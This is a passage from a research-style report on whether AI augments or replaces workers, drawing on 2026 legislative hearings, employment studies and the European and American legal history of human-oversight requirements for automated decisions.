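Nayak described OpenAI's goal of certifying the AI skills of 10 million Americans by 2030, its platform to match them with employers, and its free academy, which had reached more than 2.5 million people. She did not ask for a law. Employers seem to want these skills, and free lessons may help a worker who has no mentor. But training is also a convenient remedy for an AI company to recommend, because it teaches people to use the company's product without restricting what employers do with it.

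The committee's chairman, Tim Walberg, was receptive. WSJM's *Walberg leads hearing on AI in Washington* (2026) quotes him as saying that the goal should not be "to rush into sweeping new rules and regulations". He wanted schools, employers and training providers to keep pace with the technology. ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) lists the other witnesses as the founder of an AI company for schools, a University of Texas law fellow and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. Her written evidence, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2026), concentrated on the rights, safety and well-being of workers and students.

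### Who made the case in 2026

At the later hearings in the series, AI companies seldom had to make the case themselves. Two of the four witnesses at the February 3 hearing on AI at work were lawyers from firms that represent employers, according to ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on AI in the Workplace* (2026). Democrats stressed job displacement and misuse by employers, while Republicans stressed the economy. Microsoft's witness, Allyson Knox, appeared at a hearing on teaching (ACTE, *House Education and Workforce Committee Holds Hearing on AI*, 2026). The consulting firm Accenture testified at the March hearing on employer-led training (ACTE, *House Education Committee Holds Hearing on Employer-Led AI Training*, 2026).

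*Building an AI-Ready America* (2026), by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, lists the April witnesses, who included another employers' lawyer and a lobbyist for heads of human resources, but also Sara Steffens, director of worker power at We Build Progress. Of the 20 witnesses at these five hearings, two worked for a large AI developer. Another witness, union officer Tony Barlow of the Communications Workers of America, testified at a field hearing in Georgia in July.

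Legislators made the claim too. In March, Rep. Burgess Owens called AI "a tool that businesses are already using every day" and said that jobs were "evolving in real time" (*Opening Statement of Rep. Burgess Owens*, 2026). The idea was so common by then that he could have picked it up from almost any source.

The Senate's main workforce hearing, on July 29, 2026, had no witness from an AI company, but the panel's testimony was closer to the industry's forecast than Amodei's had been. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organization in Indianapolis, said AI was "reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The economist Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, told the senators that early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. She thought the weak job market for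 young people in fields exposed to AI looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models appeared.

In the press release *Sen. Banks Examines How AI is Reshaping America's Workforce* (2026), Sen. Jim Banks, the subcommittee's chairman, said the witnesses agreed that AI was changing tasks more than replacing workers outright, and that they wanted closer attention to entry-level hiring and career pipelines.

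That last warning deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it is a problem for the augmentation claim even where nobody loses a job. Heck (2026) submitted *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* on behalf of Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that promotes hiring people for their skills instead of their degrees. His team had analyzed 130 million job changes over ten years and found that workers without degrees often move up through what he calls gateway jobs. For example, a cashier becomes a customer service representative, learns to calm angry callers and persuade people, and later qualifies as a human resources assistant.

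If an AI system takes the calls and the representative supervises it, the job still exists, and the employer can truthfully say that a person is in charge. But the representative no longer learns from the difficult calls, and may not discover this until applying for the next job years later. Heck told the senators that AI could free workers from routine tasks and create demand for new expertise, but he wrote that augmentation is "a possibility" and "not the default."

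Heck's argument matters for human oversight as well as for careers. Rules that rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes need people who know the work well enough to see them. If people learn the work by doing tasks the machine now does, each generation may have fewer people who can catch its mistakes. Heck did not offer data showing that this had already happened, and his proposals were mostly about hiring. He asked Congress to remove unnecessary degree requirements for federal jobs and contracts, and to pay for careful tests of training programs.

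On December 1, 2026, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI was improving American lives. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in his testimony that AI agents had solved many long-standing problems in his field, often for people with little expertise in it, and that understanding now lagged behind the answers (Tao, *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, 2026). The other witnesses came from two life-science companies and a group called A11yVets, and none worked for a large AI developer (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026).

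Tao also concluded that human supervision was "more important than ever". He thought the country needed many more people trained to explain, audit and control AI systems, not just a person kept in the process. He asked for strenuous testing and regulation of new models, which a company could oppose even if it agreed with him about human expertise. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent scientific advice until 1995.

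AI executives continued to forecast job losses despite the optimistic testimony. In October 2026, *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) reported that experts were questioning industry chiefs' pessimism because employment had held up far better than forecast, even in occupations thought sensitive to AI.

### Bills on AI layoffs

Some senators responded to the forecasts by seeking data on layoffs. In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. When he announced the bill, Hawley cited expert projections that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years. He did not name the experts, but Amodei had given the same range over the same period. If Hawley took the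 figure from him, the company statement about jobs that most clearly influenced these bills came from an executive who rejected the claim that AI augments rather than replaces people.

Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act a month later, and John Hickenlooper, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, promoted it with him. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up the AI Workforce Research Hub that the Action Plan had proposed, and measure which tasks AI could automate. Companies could volunteer data on their use of AI. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

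The disclosure rule would leave employers a lot of room in how they answer. Suppose a lender buys a program that halves the time each loan takes, then dismisses five of its ten loan officers a year later, when interest rates have risen and fewer people want loans. It could blame the program, the rates or both. And if Palagashvili is right that AI's effect so far looks more like slower hiring, a rule triggered by mass layoffs would miss much of it. She suggested linking surveys of firms' AI use to data on their hiring and wages, and adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Congress would probably learn more from that than from employers' own explanations.

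Neither bill would stop an employer from replacing workers, and both fit the view that AI mostly augments them. Some Democrats wanted to go further. After another House hearing on AI in December 2026, Rep. Shontel Brown's *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026) called for stronger federal oversight and stronger protections for workers and communities.

### What 33 parliaments proposed

The preference for promoting AI also exists outside the United States. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches by legislators and ministers in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used multilingual word lists to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the 5,317 that connected AI with work. On 538 speeches that a researcher also classified by hand, the model's relevance classifications matched the researcher's 97.8%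 of the time.

The model then labeled what each speaker wanted to do. A speech could have up to two labels, and the percentages below are shares of all the labels in those 5,317 speeches.

| Response | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, a say for workers, bans, taxes on robots | 21.8% |
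| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Amodei's suggestion of a tax for redistribution would therefore have been unusual in most parliaments. Views on AI and work differed a good deal by party. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while roughly 80 to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers described it as an opportunity. Parties in government were somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition.

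Human oversight was a minor theme when legislators talked about AI and jobs. Chueri and Törnberg grouped the regulatory proposals by topic, and the largest group, at 36.1%, covered copyright and protection for creative workers and the media. The smallest group, at 13.0%, combined oversight with rules on platform work and algorithmic management. That group made up about 3% of all the responses. The grouping was exploratory, so these figures are rough.

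These results fit the idea that companies persuaded politicians to see AI as an opportunity, but they would look much the same if companies had persuaded nobody. A minister may back investment in AI to raise growth, relieve a labor shortage or keep up with China. Governing parties could be more enthusiastic because of lobbying, since companies have the most reason to lobby them, or because governments get blamed for weak economies. Chueri and Törnberg did not collect data on lobbying and leave the role of technology firms to future research.

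The study's design also limits what other researchers could learn about influence from its data. The data come mostly from floor debates, mainly in lower houses, so they exclude the testimony of Altman, Montgomery and Nayak. They begin in 2023, about seven years after companies started making the augmentation claim, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The study also counts "worker augmentation" as one kind of opportunity, along with productivity, competitiveness and modernization, so a legislator who promised that AI would never replace a nurse and one who wanted more data centers could have received the same label.

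## Whether AI assists or replaces workers in practice

By 2026, researchers could not clearly trace any cuts in employers' total workforces in the United States, France or Canada to AI. But employers in the United States and France were hiring noticeably fewer young people into the jobs whose tasks AI does best. A technology company can cite the lack of overall job cuts clearly traced to AI as evidence that AI assists workers. The drop in hiring is harder to reconcile with that claim, because AI does not assist people who are not hired.

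### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, as rated by GPT-4.

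Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. The study's headline figure of 19% refers to this gap, not to the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

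After 2022, employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell behind that of young workers elsewhere because employers hired fewer newcomers. Young workers already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or be fired, as did workers in other jobs. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of jobs grew by about 10%, while total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

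AI's contribution to this is much less certain. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the fact that exposed occupations employ more graduates. The smaller estimate is better if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic, while the larger one is better if AI hurt them because it is good at what colleges teach.

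Critics explain the findings differently. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists attributed the original version of the findings to interest rates. Iscenko and Millet (2026) pointed out that job vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. They argue that employment fell afterwards because employers had already stopped replacing people who left.

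The timing is a good reason to doubt that AI started the slump, but it does not explain 2025 and 2026 very well. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had lost only the gains they made during the pandemic. They then fell about 17 points further behind, and the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in a year even though interest rates fell. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, though the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods.

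A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The direction of the finding is probably more reliable than its size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

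### Hiring in France and Canada

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, examines hiring in more than 1,500 occupations from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Translators and journalists were among the most exposed to AI.

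Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% after November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap shrinks with age. But young people also left permanent jobs less often, with departures falling by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

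Because departures have also fallen, the drop in hiring is larger than the drop in jobs. Suppose young people in an exposed occupation used to start 1,000 permanent jobs a year and leave 1,000. They would now start about 720 and leave about 770. Hiring would be down by 280 a year, but the number of young people in the occupation would shrink by only about 50 a year. Le Monde Informatique put the fall in exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year, which is also not a count of lost jobs. Some of the drop in hiring may result from the drop in departures, since an employer does not have to replace someone who stays. Firms that reported using AI intensively had total employment similar to that of other firms.

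In November 2026, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), had similar findings. It found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for workers aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. It was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, which doesn't fit well with the theory that AI mainly hurts graduates.

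### Why the studies disagree

These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the studies measure different things. The American and French figures compare jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed. The Canadian study examined whether AI caused the overall decline in youth hiring. If hiring fell by 30% in exposed jobs and 22% in the rest, one researcher could correctly report a gap of 8 points, and another could correctly report that most of the decline had nothing to do with AI.

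The countries also had different economies. Mehdi and Frenette list several factors besides AI that could have affected Canadian jobs, including adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. *The Weakest Link*, a report on young Canadians by the Ottawa research center CSLS, found that the slowing economy was clearly part of the explanation. A general slump cuts hiring in every kind of job, so it would make any effect of AI harder to see and give researchers less reason to look for one.

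Some Canadian evidence resembles the American pattern. The Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk in highly exposed occupations had risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people found it harder to get such jobs, not because more workers lost or left them. But the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so it has the same timing problem as the American data. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also found that employment had adjusted mainly through hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites similar results for the United States and Britain.

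None of these studies found a large fall in total employment, so the disagreement is about whether AI explains the poor prospects of people starting out. Even if it does, most existing workers would still have their jobs. But companies rarely limited their assurances that AI would not replace people to those who already had jobs.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Employment records do not show how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used, estimates this from conversations with Claude. A Claude model matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in different occupations, and labels how the person and Claude divided the work.

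The two automated patterns are the feedback loop and handing over a whole task. In the augmented patterns, the person revises a draft with the model, asks it to explain something, or asks it to check work they have already done.

By this method, Anthropic's January 2026 report classed 52% of conversations in the chat application as augmentation and 45% as automation. Its previous report classed 47% as augmentation and 49% as automation.

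The labels describe only the conversation and don't capture what happens to the work afterwards. A lawyer who asks Claude for a complete contract and then spends the afternoon rewriting it counts as automating. A shopkeeper who has Claude explain how to do the accounts, and then stops paying a bookkeeper, counts as augmented, which is accurate for the shopkeeper but leaves out the bookkeeper's lost work.

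Still, the labels are related to employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared automated, augmented and total use together with changes in employment by occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of automated use, which is roughly the distance between an average occupation and one in the top sixth. Augmented use had no clear effect on this group and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Index data from September 2025 to April 2026 gave similar results, with employment among the young growing about 8 points less for each standard deviation of automated use.

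This is the best evidence that the difference between assisting and replacing matters for employment, but it does not show that redesigning the products would have saved the jobs. People probably hand over whole tasks in occupations where AI does them well, and employers in those occupations would need fewer junior workers however the software was designed.

### How assistance can reduce employment

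A tool that makes each worker faster lets an employer produce the same amount with fewer workers, but it also lowers costs, which may attract enough new customers to keep them all employed. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes replacement and higher labor demand as opposing effects and concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect.

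The optimistic case requires a large rise in demand. The lender whose program halves the time its officers spend on each application needs twice as many applications to keep all ten officers. If officers' pay makes up half the cost of processing a loan, the program cuts that cost by a quarter. Even if the lender passes on all of the saving, demand would have to double in response to a 25% fall in price, so each 1% cut would have to bring in about 2.4% more business. Some markets respond that strongly, but many do not, and demand for mortgages is limited because a person needs only one.

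Computer programming may be a current example. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, noted that employment in the sector had fallen over two years in both the United States and France, while the value the sector produced was rising.

Some evidence from before ChatGPT points the other way. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 increased sales and employment afterwards. Employment grew even in occupations that researchers had classed as replaceable. But the firms may have grown partly by taking customers from rivals that did not adopt AI, so the effect on employment across a whole country could be less positive. The AI of 2017 was also much less able to do a junior employee's work than today's AI.

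### The direction of technology as a choice

Several economists accept that AI may replace workers but deny that it has to. Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* takes its name from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He argues that machines that imitate people can substitute for them, so workers lose the bargaining power that gets them a share of what they produce. The trap is that workers lose political influence along with their income, and with it the means to change the outcome. He argues that people remain indispensable when machines instead do things people cannot.

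He also thinks that imitation is an unambitious goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every task of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and tunics, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the gains since then came from doing new things. He thinks tax policy wrongly favors automation. If two firms earn the same profit but one has a thousand employees and the other has none, the first generates payroll and income taxes that the second avoids.

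Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson reach a similar conclusion in their paper on pro-worker AI. They define technology as pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable. Of the kinds of technology they distinguish, only the kind that creates new tasks is sure to help workers. A tool that augments existing work may not help them, as their example of aircraft mechanics shows. They argue that the market supplies too little pro-worker AI and that governments should encourage more of it.

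Autor and the Google executive James Manyika argued in their 2025 *Atlantic* essay, *A Better Way to Think About AI*, that an automation tool has to work almost every time because nobody is there to correct it, while a collaboration tool can be useful despite its flaws if an expert is using it. They compared automation that only partly works to jumping halfway across a canyon. Companies that build tools for experts should therefore get more value from imperfect AI than companies that try to replace experts too early.

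### Whether AI can be built only to assist

It is hard to limit AI to assisting workers because giving good advice and making the decision take mostly the same skill. A program that can recommend which loan applicants to refuse can also refuse them, so the lender can remove the loan officer without buying anything new. Anthropic's business customers and chat users have access to the same family of models, and the businesses mostly use them to automate work. The buyer largely decides whether AI assists or replaces workers and can reverse that decision, as the lender in Zhejiang did when it put loan officers back in charge in 2023.

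Some tools depend on a person. A program that recommends tests to an aircraft mechanic still needs someone to carry them out, and a loan officer may know things about an applicant that nobody has written down. But these tools protect jobs only as long as the machine can't do the person's part, and that can change quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that AI models' score on one software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Autor and Manyika's advice has the same weakness, because it is best while automation is unreliable.

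This is a serious objection to a vendor that promises its model will only ever assist. It is a weaker objection to the economists, who are mostly arguing about where money goes. A government could tax labor and software more evenly, or pay for tools that help nurses take on work that now requires a doctor, even if AI models remained capable of replacing people. An employer who would save only a little by automating might then keep the staff. Where automation saves a lot, a modest tax change probably would not be enough, and such cases will become more common as models improve.

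### The claim as a description and as a forecast

The claim that AI augments rather than replaces people is about half right as a description of how people use Anthropic's chat application today, and mostly wrong for businesses that build Claude into their software. It fits the experience of most people who already had jobs in 2022. A company may be entirely accurate in describing its own product this way, but the evidence does not support the claim for AI in general.

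As a forecast that AI will not replace workers, the claim has survived so far for total employment. For young people in exposed occupations, the American and French evidence counts against it, even if AI accounts for only part of the gap. The design commitment fares worse, because customers can automate with the same models that assist other people. (Who should answer for a mistake, the claim's remaining meaning, is not something that employment data can settle.)

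Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, when two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were already using generative AI. Contrary to the claim that AI augments rather than replaces workers, the firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, while bringing larger productivity gains.

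## Where legal requirements for human oversight came from

France restricted decisions made by computer in 1978, 39 years before IBM published its principles for AI. The European Union adopted similar rules in 1995 and 2016, and other countries followed its example. Technology companies therefore did not invent the idea that people should make important decisions about other people, though they may have influenced how legislators wrote the later rules.

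### The French law of 1978

In early 1974 a French government project called SAFARI caused an outcry in the press. It would have used a single identifier for each person across all public files. The prime minister forbade government departments to link any more files without his permission, and had the justice minister set up a commission to propose safeguards.

The Commission Informatique et libertés ("computing and freedoms", 1975) found few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's liberty. It worried more about the future, and partly about the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. The commission wrote that a program could detect contradictions in its data but could not recognize a biased or unjust conclusion, and that the people who used the result would usually have an interest in citing the computer's authority anyway.

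The commission thought computers would be useful if people used them to inform and prepare decisions rather than make them, and really exercised their own judgment before deciding. It made an exception for decisions that had to be automatic in any case. Licklider had proposed a similar division of work in 1960, and companies would promise one from about 2016. The slogan "augment, not replace" leaves out the commission's condition that people must actually use their judgment.

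France's social security system was already using computers to profile doctors' prescriptions, and the commission expected that computers could profile judges too. It pointed out that a court often overturned by higher courts was not necessarily a bad one, because its reading of the law might prevail later. It therefore wanted a person to examine the matter seriously before anyone acted on statistics about human behavior.

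The law's final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), limits the use of automated profiles in decisions that involve judging a person's behavior. Courts may not base such decisions on a profile of the person, and public bodies and private companies may not use a profile as the *sole* basis. The law also gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them, which is a form of due process.

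For companies, whether the restriction applied therefore already depended on what the person reviewing the profile contributed.

Communist senators shared the government's concern. In their rival bill, *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique* (Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe, 1977), they warned against letting a computer alone produce a stereotyped image of a person.

### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

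*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces rules of this kind back to the French law and counts fewer than a handful of countries that had one before the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law. Article 15 required member states to let people refuse to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The decision had to have legal effects or affect the person significantly.

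When the European Commission proposed an earlier version in 1990, it said that people had an interest in taking part in decisions that mattered to them, and that they would lose any influence if powerful institutions judged them only on their "data shadow", the image of them in stored records. The Commission also feared that a machine's result would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Bygrave infers a further concern with human dignity, and suggests that being judged by a machine could sometimes be insulting enough to count as a significant effect.

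The article's wording poorly reflects the fear that people would defer to computers. A clerk who gives too much weight to a computer's result still formally makes the decision. Read literally, "solely" would cover a bank with no loan officers but not a bank whose officers always followed the computer's recommendation, even though the Commission had warned about such officers.

Bygrave dealt with this by interpreting "solely" loosely. If it meant that people had played no part, the article would never apply, because people write the programs. He thought the article should cover any decision on which nobody exercised real influence, even if someone was formally responsible for it. On his reading, it would cover both banks.

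Even so, Article 15 gave people less protection than it seemed to. Member states could let automated decisions go ahead unless the person objected. If the objection succeeded, the organization only had to review its criteria critically and could then keep them. Bygrave also thought in 2000 that such fully automated decisions were still far from widespread, so the article had little to restrict.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

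The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, two months before Satya Nadella's *Slate* essay about the partnership between people and AI. As a regulation, the GDPR applies directly in every member state, unlike a directive. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". As in the 1995 directive, the decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. But Article 22 also covers decisions that do not evaluate someone's personal traits, because it treats profiling as only one kind of automated processing.

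There are three exceptions. An organization may automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A lender can therefore comply in two ways. It can have loan officers who really decide each application, in which case Article 22 does not apply, or it can let a program decide under one of the exceptions and provide a person for applicants who ask. The second way needs far fewer officers if most refused applicants never ask.

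*The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a book chapter comparing the two articles, argues that Article 22 looks stronger than Article 15, but doubts whether the protection is as strong as it looks. Courts have since had to decide how broadly Article 22 applies. It remains in force in the EU, but the UK has replaced its version with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

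French officials had also noticed how easily an organization could satisfy a rule about "solely" automated decisions. A study by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and a legal adviser to the government, recommended confirming that human intervention must be real, not merely formal. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said its digital law relied on transparency instead.

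### Green's 41 policies

By the early 2020s, rules and guidance on human oversight existed on several continents. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents that required or recommended human oversight of algorithms in government. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, went through academic papers and news stories, and looked for manuals, policies and court cases about controversial American risk-assessment tools used in criminal justice and child protection. He then sorted the documents by the main principle each emphasized.

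| Main principle | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Documents on the risk tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Preserve human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Much of the apparent international agreement among the 20 laws and bills in the top row comes from one European rule that other legislatures adapted. Eleven of the 20 are the GDPR, a parallel EU directive on law enforcement, and nine national laws that implement the GDPR. The other nine come from places as different as Brazil, Kenya, Bahrain and Quebec, and Green describes their restrictions as GDPR-style. South Africa passed its law in 2013, after the EU had released a draft of the GDPR.

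The figure of 14 for human discretion is an even weaker measure of how common that approach is, because ten of the documents come from Green's deliberate search for material on the risk tools. Those ten are better evidence of how the people who sell, use and rule on such tools defend them.

In 2015, Northpointe acknowledged that COMPAS, its program for estimating whether a defendant will be arrested again, could make mistakes. In its guidance, the company encouraged staff using the program to exercise their professional judgment and override the score where appropriate. Arnold Ventures, which developed a similar tool, the Public Safety Assessment, stressed that judges did not have to follow it. New Jersey's courts, which adopted that tool, wrote in 2017 that it did "not replace judicial discretion".

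In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection staff choose which cases to investigate with the help of a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The county's human services department said that supervisors had "full discretion" over these decisions. It also cited workers' willingness to use their own discretion as evidence that the tool had few or no unintended harmful effects.

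Two of the ten documents are court rulings, in which the supreme courts of Indiana (2010) and Wisconsin (2016) accepted that judges could consult risk scores when sentencing because the judges kept discretion over how to use them. The French law of 1978 appears to have forbidden this, since it barred courts from basing such decisions even partly on an automated profile. Both the French legislators and the American judges were protecting human judgment in court.

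The seven documents that call for "meaningful" human input address rubber-stamping. Two of them, the EU guidance against fabricating human involvement and similar advice from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, explain how to apply Article 22. A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that use facial recognition.

None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three recurring elements: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's recommendation. Green argues that oversight rules can make flawed tools look legitimate. He also found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works as intended. When they did discuss evidence, they usually expressed reservations, especially about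 people relying too much on algorithms.

### From a right to a duty

Article 22 restricts decisions made without a person, so a lender that adds a loan officer to its process may fall outside the article's scope. Some newer policies instead require a person to be involved. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the only law in Green's discretion group, does this for federal agencies. If a decision is likely to have a high or very high impact, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision.

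The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI brought the idea of a duty of human oversight into EU policy on AI. Its 2019 ethics guidelines list "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI and call for a "meaningful opportunity for human choice". The guidelines were voluntary, but in 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, whose Article 14 makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The proposal described oversight, along with other safeguards, as "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks to safety and fundamental rights.

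The group that wrote the guidelines had 52 members from universities, civil society and business, including employees of IBM, Google and SAP. IBM had already published its principle that AI should augment people, so it had both a reason and an opportunity to put oversight at the top of the list. But the academics and consumer advocates in the group could have wanted the same thing, and limits on automated decisions had been part of EU law since 1995. Membership gave companies access, but it is not evidence of what they asked for or whether the text changed as a result.

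### Four explanations for the spread of oversight

Legal tradition has the best evidence behind it. The French commission asked for a serious human examination before anyone acted on statistics about human behavior, and the law of 1978 restricted decisions that involved judging human behavior. A 2018 report from the Assemblée nationale describes the law, which followed the commission's work, as a reaction to linked files. This evidence reaches at least the third of the four degrees, a request followed by a matching rule. It comes close to the fourth, in which the rule-maker gives that reason, but the 2018 report was explaining the whole law, not the rule on automated profiles. The later links are also well documented, through Bygrave's account of Article 15 and the almost identical wording of Article 22.

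Professions may also have been protecting their own authority. Eight of the French commission's twelve members were judges, law professors, members of the Conseil d'État or a former head of the Paris bar, and the law that followed gave its strictest protection to court decisions. The Indiana and Wisconsin rulings likewise left judges in charge of sentencing. But a criminal sentence is among the most serious decisions a state makes about anyone, so legislators could have made the same choice without caring about judges' status. The American Medical Association's preference for "augmented intelligence" is a clearer example of a profession defending its authority, but it dates from 2018, too late to explain the European rules.

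Unions had a say in France, although it is unclear what difference it made. The commission held long discussions with the five large union confederations and the national employers' council. It recommended that employers consult works councils, which represent staff, before using computers to manage personnel, including to help choose whom to dismiss. The councils would discuss how much of the process to automate and how much to leave to human judgment of each case. The commission offered this as a suggestion, without drafting a text. Since employers also took part in the discussions, it is hard to say whose idea it was.

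Industry may also prefer oversight because it is a light duty. A company facing a ban on automated decisions, or a requirement to prove its program accurate, would probably rather let its customers keep a person in the process. This preference could help explain why the limit to "solely" automated decisions has lasted so long, but not where it came from, since the French law already had it in 1978. It explains the documents on "meaningful" input even less well, because they make the duty heavier.

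The French commission's rapporteurs, the officials who prepared its report, met computer manufacturers, service companies, computing specialists and users about ten times. According to the report, the manufacturers, of which IBM was the most powerful, wanted national rules to be as similar as possible. Computing specialists had reservations about keeping records of how programs processed data, because the programs changed so often. The commission still wanted records kept where the consequences for people were appreciable. Neither the manufacturers' request nor the specialists' reservations had much to do with who should make a decision.

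The American documents on risk tools are the best evidence that legal requirements for human oversight came from industry, but they are still weak evidence. Northpointe said in 2015 that staff could override its scores, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores because the judges kept their discretion. However, Northpointe was advising its users, not asking for a legal rule, and judges would have had their own reasons to insist on discretion.

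The law may also have influenced the companies. After 1978, anyone selling scoring software to a French bank had a reason to say that it only helped staff decide, and after 1995 the same was true across the EU. IBM and Microsoft both sold software in Europe throughout this period. No document shows that their principles began as legal advice, and the companies gave other reasons for them, mainly the need to win trust. But by 2017, a company that promised its products would augment people rather than replace them was also describing those products in the way least likely to bring its European customers under Article 22.

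## The US exemption for software that supports doctors

In December 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. Software qualifies only if its maker intends doctors to be able to check the reasons for its advice rather than rely mainly on it. The exemption is the clearest early case of a law using the distinction between supporting and replacing people to decide which software to regulate. IBM had lobbied for years to keep its Watson system out of the device rules, and Congress gave it part of what it wanted.

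### IBM's case for Watson

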